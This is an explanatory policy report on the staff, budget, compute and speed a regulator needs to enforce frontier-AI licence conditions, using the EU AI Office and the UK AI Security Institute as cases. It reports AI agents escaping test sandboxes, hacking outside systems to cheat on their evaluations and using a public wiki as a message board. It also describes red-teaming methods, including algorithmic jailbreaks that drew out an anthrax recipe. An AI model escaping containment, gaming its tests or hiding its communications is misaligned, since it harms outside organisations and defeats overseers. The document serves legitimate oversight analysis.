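# What a Regulator Needs to Enforce AI Licence Conditions: Technical Staff, Budget, Compute and Speed of Response

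## What AI licence conditions are and what it takes to enforce them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then offer the models to customers over the internet or publish them in full for anyone to download. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed that governments license this work, much as they license airlines, banks and nuclear plants. A developer would need a licence before it trained or released a frontier model, and would keep the licence only while it met the conditions.

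Two conditions recur in the proposals. The developer must red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it do harmful things or to defeat its safeguards, and must protect its chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. These conditions are of little use unless someone can tell whether a company has obeyed them. A licensing body, the public authority that can grant, suspend or withdraw licences, would do that checking. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, named four things this body would need: its own technical staff, money, computing power ("compute") for its own experiments, and speed, which may matter most. Technical staff here means people who can build, run and judge tests, not lawyers and policy officials.

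A licence differs from other kinds of regulation in when the state steps in. A licensed activity is illegal until the authority has reviewed and approved it, and the authority can later withdraw its approval. Under a disclosure rule, a company must publish or hand over facts about its model, but nobody has to approve them. Registration puts the model on an official list, so that the government knows it exists and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Fines come after a rule is broken. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing by how much official review comes before permission, and they acknowledge that a scheme's name can be misleading. American pesticide "registration", for instance, is effectively a licence because it involves a detailed evaluation of the product's costs and benefits.

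### Licences to train and licences to release

A government can require a licence at more than one point in a model's life. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. (Two dozen people wrote the white paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would need the licences.) A deployment licence resembles drug approval, in that the developer must show that the finished product meets safety standards before putting it on the market.

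The case for licensing development as well as deployment is that models can pose risks before they are released. Thieves or insiders can take a model while it is still in the laboratory. Companies use new models internally and try them out on small groups of testers well before general release. Some models may never go on sale, because their owners would rather use them to produce inventions and sell those. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most holders of certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security risks and accept inspections. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, and they thought it potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

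Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had made the argument from theft to senators three months earlier. In testimony of 19 April 2023, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), Matheny called for "a licensing regime, a governance system of guardrails" around the models, the compute that goes into them and the publication of trained models. The testimony is less direct about what the government would need to run such a regime. Matheny told the senators that assessing AI takes expertise "concentrated in the private sector", and that the technology typically outpaces government policy. The proposed remedies were for the Defense Department, not for a licensing body: recruiting private-sector experts on short or part-time appointments, making companies report large computing clusters and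 training runs, and paying for research into controls built into chips and ways of evaluating a model before deployment.

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an outline for AI legislation (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that work on sophisticated general-purpose models or on models for high-risk situations. To get a licence, according to Guha and colleagues, a company would have to register its models, run programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, and submit to audits. The outline has not become law.

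*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much more detailed procedure, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer who plans a training run above a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies) first needs a training authorisation. The application includes details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will grow during training, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, which is monitored, the regulator draws up a line-by-line list of requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The experiments take place after training, and if the results satisfy the list, the regulator issues a document that sets out where and how the developer may legally deploy the model. The regulator's engineers would therefore work alongside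 the developer for months and have to write the requirements before the model is finished.

Other proposals reach the owners of the hardware too. In Smith's example Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would hold one licence to train a model in them and another to release it. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal written after the Seoul AI summit of 2024, would turn the national AI safety institutes into regulators with three licences to give:

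- a training licence, for models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train;
- a compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, with duties to track hardware and to know their customers;
- an application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model, which would be automatic where the application adds no significant capability.

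The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and bring criminal cases. The licence thresholds would affect its workload. A data centre would reach the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second with roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023. Running at full capacity, it would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to complete one training run of 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many operators who could not train a frontier model in any useful time, and somebody would have to inspect each of them.

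### Could a government do it?

Guha and colleagues have "significant concerns" about whether the US government can hire, train and keep the technical staff needed to define licensing criteria, approve applications, monitor licensees and revoke licences. Even a well-staffed regulator would face some of the problems they describe. Crash-test designers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so it is unclear what a test should imitate. Developers also update their models constantly, and the regulator must decide which updates are big enough to require a new licence. If small, cheap models keep catching up with large ones, the regulator could also receive more applications than it can handle.

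Some legislators shared the worry. At a House Science Committee hearing on 22 June 2023, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told witnesses that in many cases Congress does not know enough to create a licensing regime. She found registration with third-party audits less daunting.

Those who favour licensing mostly accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Anderljung and colleagues agree that a regulator with too little expertise is easy for the industry to capture and enforces little, so they want governments to invest in expertise now. Smith expects a licensing body to rely on contractors and partnerships but thinks it will eventually need in-house scientists and engineers. Such a body could build on the Commerce Department's experience with export controls on advanced hardware, and on the Energy Department's national laboratories,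 supercomputers and long practice in guarding nuclear secrets. *Certified Safe* forecasts a small pool of models needing approval rather than a flood of applicants, because dangerous capabilities require such large investments. Which forecast holds depends on how fast cheap models catch up and where the threshold is set. ControlAI's compute licence shows how easily a low threshold produces many applicants.

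*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a lack of technical people in government from a lack of technical tools anywhere. Salaries can fix only the first. The paper found that in 2024 no method existed to verify whether somebody was training a large model, that a wide range of risks had no evaluations at all, and that developers had found it hard to keep weights from leaking. Even a licensing body with excellent staff cannot test for a danger if nobody knows how to. Smith proposes giving the body the money and compute to develop the missing methods itself. That is plausible, but it makes the regulator a research laboratory as well as an inspectorate, and much more expensive.

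### Two conditions, four tasks

To enforce a licence condition, a regulator has to write it precisely, check that the company meets it, detect any breach, and respond. The two common conditions differ considerably in the technical staff, budget, compute and speed of response these tasks require.

A licence condition has to be written specifically enough to enforce. "Red-team the model before release" is too vague, because a company could satisfy it by having one employee test the model for an afternoon. A usable version names the harms to look for, the testers' qualifications, the access and time they get, and the result that blocks a release. Anderljung and colleagues want testers with long experience of the newest models, because drawing out a hidden ability is often an "art", and they warn that a shallow exercise gives false assurance. Officials can hardly set these requirements without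 having run tests of their own, which takes technical staff and some compute. "Secure the chips and weights" calls for specialists in cybersecurity and computer engineering. Smith's version of this condition covers who may access the model, programmes against insider threats, and hardware-level protection for the weights. Both conditions go out of date, so the regulator also needs to be able to write and revise them quickly.

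**Checking.** The simplest check on red-teaming is to read the developer's report. A competent reader can judge the method from it, but can't tell how hard the testers tried. To find out, the licensing body has to repeat some of the tests, which requires access to the unreleased model, compute to run it on, and staff who are free in the few weeks before launch. It also needs tests that the developer has not seen. Guha and colleagues point out that a company could adjust a model to fail a known benchmark while keeping the ability that the benchmark measures.

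Inspectors check security mostly through site visits. They have to find out who can copy the weights and whether the locks work, which takes staff time and money but very little compute. Counting chips is also feasible. Finding out what the chips have been computing is much harder, which is why Reuel and colleagues discuss chips that limit or report their own operations. A government can have licensed private auditors do some of this work, but it then has to supervise them.

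**Detecting a breach.** The regulator would learn from the news if a company publicly launched an untested model, but other breaches are harder to detect. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, first among its five implementation challenges. A developer might also update an approved model until the test results no longer apply to it. To detect such breaches, the licensing body has information requests (formal demands for documents or answers, with penalties where the law provides them), compulsory incident reports, site visits and protection for whistleblowers. These require investigators and lawyers, but someone with technical knowledge must decide what to ask for, and a changed model may need new tests and so more compute.

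Some thefts of model weights are more visible than others. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them publicly on several websites within a week. A foreign intelligence service that copied a set of weights would keep quiet, so the regulator would depend on the company's own logs and on its willingness to report what it finds in them.

Speed matters most when the regulator has to respond to a problem. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so an order to suspend it still works after release. But nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, and withdrawing the licence at that point punishes the company without reducing the danger. A licensing body with few staff would therefore do best to use them for checks in advance, especially on security and on models whose weights the developer plans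 to publish. It also needs surge capacity, the ability to handle several urgent tests or incidents at once, because launches and thefts will not come at an even pace.

Officials who have the power to punish don't always use it. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation of American clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sampled trials broke federal reporting rules. The law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials still avoided imposing them. To penalise violations, a regulator needs staff who can prove a breach and a budget that can cover a lawsuit.

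### Where permission is compulsory today

As of December 2026, no Western jurisdiction has a general licence requirement for training or releasing frontier models. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over these models, including the power to restrict their sale, but developers don't need prior approval. The United States has a nominally voluntary arrangement for early government access to models. After the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models out of public use, the Center for American Progress called the result an emerging system of "de facto licensing".

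China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force on 15 August 2023. They require anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A filing is formally a notice, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, so it works as a licence to release. Companies don't need to file to train a model or to run a service that isn't open to the public. The regulator can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. It counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

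The provider runs the first round of tests itself or hires a third party to do it. These tests at first followed TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including content that offends against "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy, and it requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample from the bank and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials in the regulator's local offices then put their own questions to the model. Fixed quotas like these probably allow an office to get through hundreds of filings without much frontier expertise. They suit rules about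 what a chatbot may say, but it is harder to set a pass mark for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a single success by one patient attacker matters more than the average result.

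## The EU AI Office: strong legal powers, few technical staff

The EU does not require a licence for AI models, but since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand a developer's internal documents, test its models, order it to reduce a risk and take a model off the European market. A licensing body would do much the same after granting a licence, so the EU's first months of enforcement are a fair test of the resources such a body would need. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, national authorities enforce the rules on most uses of AI, but only the Commission enforces those on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

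Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes further duties for providers of the most advanced models. They must report serious incidents and address risks of large-scale harm ("systemic risks" in the Act), such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. These duties overlap with the red-teaming and security conditions in licensing proposals. They took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask companies to cooperate.

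### Four powers and one ceiling

An enforcement case normally starts with an information request. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline chosen by the Commission, and the fines for a misleading answer. The Commission can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

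If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model to check compliance. The Office can also evaluate an advanced model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal warning from its scientific advisers. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. The Office can then require access to the model through an API (the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model) or by other means, including the source code.

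The Commission's detailed procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go further by allowing access to the model weights, the servers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. This partly addresses a concern raised in the licensing debate that a company could adjust its model to a test it has seen.

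Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with its basic duties, take measures against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Article calls these orders "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine. An order to reduce a systemic risk is lawful only if an Article 92 evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern", so an Office that cannot carry out evaluations cannot use this power. Orders to withdraw or recall a model do not require an evaluation, but a company would surely go to court over a withdrawal order that was not based on tests. A company can also offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which can make them binding and close the matter.

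Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The paper also gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no lower tier. The same ceiling covers breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer information requests properly, refusing access and ignoring an order. This is sensible, because a lower ceiling for refusing access would make it cheaper for a company with something to hide to keep inspectors out.

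Before it can fine a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft rules allowed 14 days, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and has prima facie evidence of a breach.

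Until August 2027, the AI Office cannot use its full powers on models that were on the market before August 2025, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. This limit matters less each month as developers replace those models.

### How many people work on it

Published headcounts for the Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different groups. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a total for autumn 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported newer figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI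 Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted both that unit and the one for regulation and compliance.

| People | Whom the figure counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | The whole Office | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
| More than 140 | The whole Office | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| More than 40 | The safety unit | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
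| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | 28 July 2026 | Stan |
| 71 | The safety unit plus the regulation and compliance unit | Late July 2026 | Politis |
| About 40 | New posts for those two units, expected during 2027 | Late July 2026 | Politis |

The figures of 36 and "more than 40" probably describe the same unit. Departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, could explain the gap. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If "most" means between just over half and nearly all, the Office has somewhere between 20 and 40 people who could build a test of a frontier model or judge someone else's. A cybersecurity background is useful for inspecting a company's defences, but less so for assessing whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

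The Office sent its first round of information requests to more than 30 providers. The two units have 71 people, or about two for each provider, with perhaps one of them in the safety unit. These officials also have other work, and amendments to the Act in 2026 made the Office responsible for supervising AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms.

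The 40 new posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted them to have at least 200, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Why hiring is slow

In autumn 2025 the Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, taxed very lightly. Those are good salaries almost anywhere in Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to compete on pay.

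Besides pay, nationality requirements and slow recruitment make it harder for the Office to hire. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface called the pool of European AI talent very small, and many of those people prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. Recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays more and can hire people of nearly any nationality.

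The Office has attracted strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, but its senior posts were harder to fill. In autumn 2025, more than a year after the Office's launch, the safety unit had no head. Filling the post of lead scientific adviser took long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the start of August 2026.

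### Outside experts and other people's computers

The Act provides for a Scientific Panel to make up some of the shortfall. Its 60 independent members serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate models and can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which gives it grounds to evaluate the model. The Commission can also appoint members directly as evaluators, without a further selection procedure. The panel gives the Office access to experts whom the citizenship rule would keep off its staff. The European Commission lists 13 members from countries outside the EU, including Canada, the United States and China. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper on licensing frontier models, is a member.

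However, most members of the panel have full-time jobs at universities, and the panel started late. The Commission adopted rules for setting it up in March 2025. In July 2025 the Commission was counting on the panel to cover the year in which the Act's duties applied but the Office could not yet enforce them, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), 303 days into that year.

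The Office can also hire evaluators from a standing list or through ordinary public procurement. Under the procedural rules, the Commission is to consider whether an evaluator shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable but awkward to apply, because few outside organisations know how to test frontier models, and many of those learned by working for the developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. The rules don't forbid recent contracts with providers outright, so the Commission may have to choose between an expert with industry ties and a less experienced independent evaluator.

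The procedural rules let the Office test models on the developer's compute. When a tester uses an API, the model runs on the company's servers, and the Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and how many queries it must handle. The Office then needs only enough hardware to send questions and grade the answers, which saves a great deal of money. But somebody still has to inspect the company's systems to verify that the model behind the API is the one customers get.

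Some tests involve more than asking the model questions. A tester might retrain a copy of the model to find out which abilities its safeguards hide. The Office would need its own chips to do this, or extensive rights to use the company's machines, which the rules allow it to request. The Commission's announcement of enforcement lists the panel, the scientific adviser and three channels for complaints and whistleblowers among the Office's resources, but no computing facility.

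The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds some testing capacity. By 10 September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office had the power to compel access.

### Who pays

Developers pay no fee for supervision under the AI Act, so the Office depends on the general EU budget. Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, but did not say what period that covered. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the largest online platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee that covers most of the cost of supervising them.

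The European Commission's *Rapport de la Commission au Parlement européen et au Conseil* (2026), the latest annual accounts for that fee, shows what a better-established regulator in the same department costs. In 2025 the Commission spent €46.14 million on the Digital Services Act, of which fees covered €42.56 million, or 92%. The fee-funded work cost an average of almost €1.8 million for each of the 24 platforms and search engines the law covered at the end of the year. Half of the fee money, €21.15 million, paid for staff equivalent to about 138 full-time posts. Much of the rest went on outside expertise and computer services, including €1 million for the Commission's own centre for algorithmic transparency and €3.54 million for nine technical support contracts.

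The accounts also put the average annual cost of a post, with overheads, at €237,657 for a permanent or temporary official and €126,839 for a contract employee. At those rates, the 71 people in the AI Office's two main units would cost between €9 million and €17 million a year, depending on the mix. The 40 new posts are contract positions and would add about €5 million. These sums are small compared with the companies' revenues and even the fines. The Commission could afford many more people at its own rates, but has difficulty finding AI specialists who will accept them.

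Charging companies a fee doesn't make hiring faster. The Commission recruited 80 people for the Digital Services Act in 2025, but they arrived later than planned, and the year's total staffing fell short of the forecast. Although platforms funded the work, the Commission had to follow the same hiring procedures. A fee would protect an AI regulator's budget from competing claims on public money, but the regulator would need different staff rules to hire quickly.

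### The first case, by date

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. According to Stan, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. OpenAI confirmed the break-in about a week before the Commission's powers began. An Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

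It is not entirely clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal questions. The Office sent its first requests, to more than 30 providers, in late August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission would not say whether the two companies were among them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both received theirs in October. If so, the Office waited between 60 and 73 days before using its simplest power on the two companies with the most publicised incidents. By then both had handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office sent the formal requests after it judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

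| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the step before | Days since 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI confirms the Hugging Face break-in | – | 7 to 13 before |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin | 7 to 13 | 0 |
| 10 August | Rules for evaluations and fines take effect | 8 | 8 |
| Late August | First requests go to more than 30 providers | 2 to 3 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman warns that it can recall models | About 2 weeks | 40 |
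| 9 October | The Scientific Panel meets about loss-of-control incidents | 28 | 68 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 5 | 73 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may be close | 51 | 124 |

The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg's sources said in December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Office had therefore taken only the first of its four formal steps against the two companies 124 days after its powers began and about 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's flagship at the time of the break-in was a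 model called Sol, but by 10 September ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra.

The same months showed how much the Office depends on others to detect a breach. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks by then. OpenAI had filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. On 11 September, outside researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI agents had made in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software. Members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

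### Does the Act reach testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Scannell also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

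An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources also raised the argument that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

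Scannell's is the plainer reading of the exemption as Euronews describes it. The Commission's makes more practical sense, because the harm to an outside company is the same whether or not the model was on sale. But even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, it helps only after an escape. The official concedes that the Office will not police a test environment while the model is still inside it. More staff would not give the Office the power to act earlier, but a development licence could make secure containment a condition from the start and let the regulator inspect the test environment before anything went wrong.

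### Which delays came from staffing

The law gave the Office no enforcement powers for a year, so it could not compel OpenAI to do anything when the company's agents attacked RubyGems in May or when the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. The panel that should have filled the gap was late for administrative reasons. The procedural rules caused almost no delay, since they took effect eight days after the powers did and the Office did not need them to send an information request.

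The wait between 2 August and the requests to the two companies was largely the Commission's choice. It could have sent them on the first day under Article 91. It tried voluntary cooperation first, perhaps because that usually brings answers sooner or because its staff were busy with 30 other providers. The Commission was not unusually slow for a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny.

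A shortage of technical staff is the most likely cause of delay in the next stage, assessing the replies. A lawyer can send a request from a template, but judging whether a company's account of its test environment is believable takes someone who has built one. The law sets no deadline for this assessment, and at least 51 days passed between the requests and the Bloomberg report. Doubts about the exemption for testing could also have slowed the work, since the Commission will not want to lose its first case in court. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

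More staff would help less with the stages after that. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under that law. The case took two years even though the team had grown to about 138 full-time posts by then, nearly twice as many as in the AI Office's two units. A fair procedure has to include preliminary findings and let the company see the file and reply, all of which takes time.

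The Office can skip most of these steps by using its emergency power to keep a model off the market. To do so, it needs officials who can establish within days that a company has probably broken the rules and that the danger is serious. The roughly 36 people in the safety unit are best placed to do that. In an emergency they would have to set aside their work on other providers, and two emergencies at once would leave the Office with almost no spare staff.

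## The UK AI Security Institute: technical staff and compute without powers to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with perhaps 20 to 40 in the EU's AI Office. But the Institute has no legal powers, so it can't demand a model or a document, fine a company or delay a launch. It tests frontier models because the developers agree to it. Its record is therefore good evidence of how much of a licensing body's work capable staff can do when developers cooperate voluntarily.

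### Three years of hiring

The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, first wanted the taskforce to build up British AI capabilities, but his government turned it towards safety that summer (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, the world's first such government body. It took its present name in February 2025.

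The AI Security Institute hired 23 researchers in its first few months and had more than 30 by May 2024. By August 2025 it employed about 250 people, of whom about 90 were technical. It now lists "100+" technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, which probably leaves out those other teams. Even with plenty of money and the prime minister's backing, the institute took about three years to build a technical staff of 100.

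The institute receives £66 million a year. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is almost two more years of funding at the current rate. (Its American counterpart has about $15 million this year.)

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), well above the usual civil service scale, because the institute adds an allowance for technical skills to the standard salary. The EU AI Office offers at most $120,000, though lower taxes there narrow the gap. Paying 100 people the British maximum would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or 22% of the institute's annual budget. The institute can also hire people of nearly any nationality, and an American computer scientist, Xander Davies, leads its red team.

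Many of the institute's recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The New York Times reports. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might have been worth $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called selling an "expensive" choice but the right one. A licensing body would have to ask its recruits to sell any shares in the companies it licensed, which could put off some good candidates.

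### What happens in a pre-deployment evaluation

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes its method. Staff do much of the work before the developer hands over the model. They first trace how a model could help someone cause harm, and write tasks that measure the abilities needed at each stage. They try the tasks on people or older models for comparison. They also plan the experiments and draft the report in advance, so that reviewers can find mistakes before testing begins. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute "moves as quickly as a tech startup" and begins large-scale tests as soon as it gets a model.

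The institute next asks for access to the version of the model that the public will get and to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The helpful-only version matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to explain it. The institute also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. It asks to talk to the developer's own testers, and asks the company to promise not to log its queries.

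Staff then try to draw out everything the model can do. They rewrite the instructions, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and build software that lets it work through a long task and recover from errors. Some tasks are questions, and another AI model marks the answers using an expert's guide. In others, known as "capture the flag", the model must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The most expensive tests compare people who have the model's help with people who can only search the internet. Staff tune their setup on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would exaggerate its abilities.

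The institute tests safeguards separately, on the version of the model with its refusals in place. In a test observed by The New York Times, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations on the request until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said.

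Under the institute's 2024 scheme, which it called a work in progress, staff move to the next tier when a result at the current one is worrying.

| Tier | What staff do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Hand-tuned instructions, new attacks and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
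| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human volunteers | Several weeks |

Testing a model that caused concern at all three tiers would take a month or more. The developer decides how long testers get, and outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Even 20 working days might not be enough. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be for the results to apply to the new one.

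These evaluations are also frequent. A minister said in November 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). That is more than one a month over its first two years, so some evaluations must have overlapped.

### What the tests changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States given access to test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports, from the institute's results, that Mythos completed all 32 steps in three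 of its ten attempts. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences.

Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours that spring and extracted hacking tips. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that two system cards, in which developers publish their test results, each list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered. One covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the other covers Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

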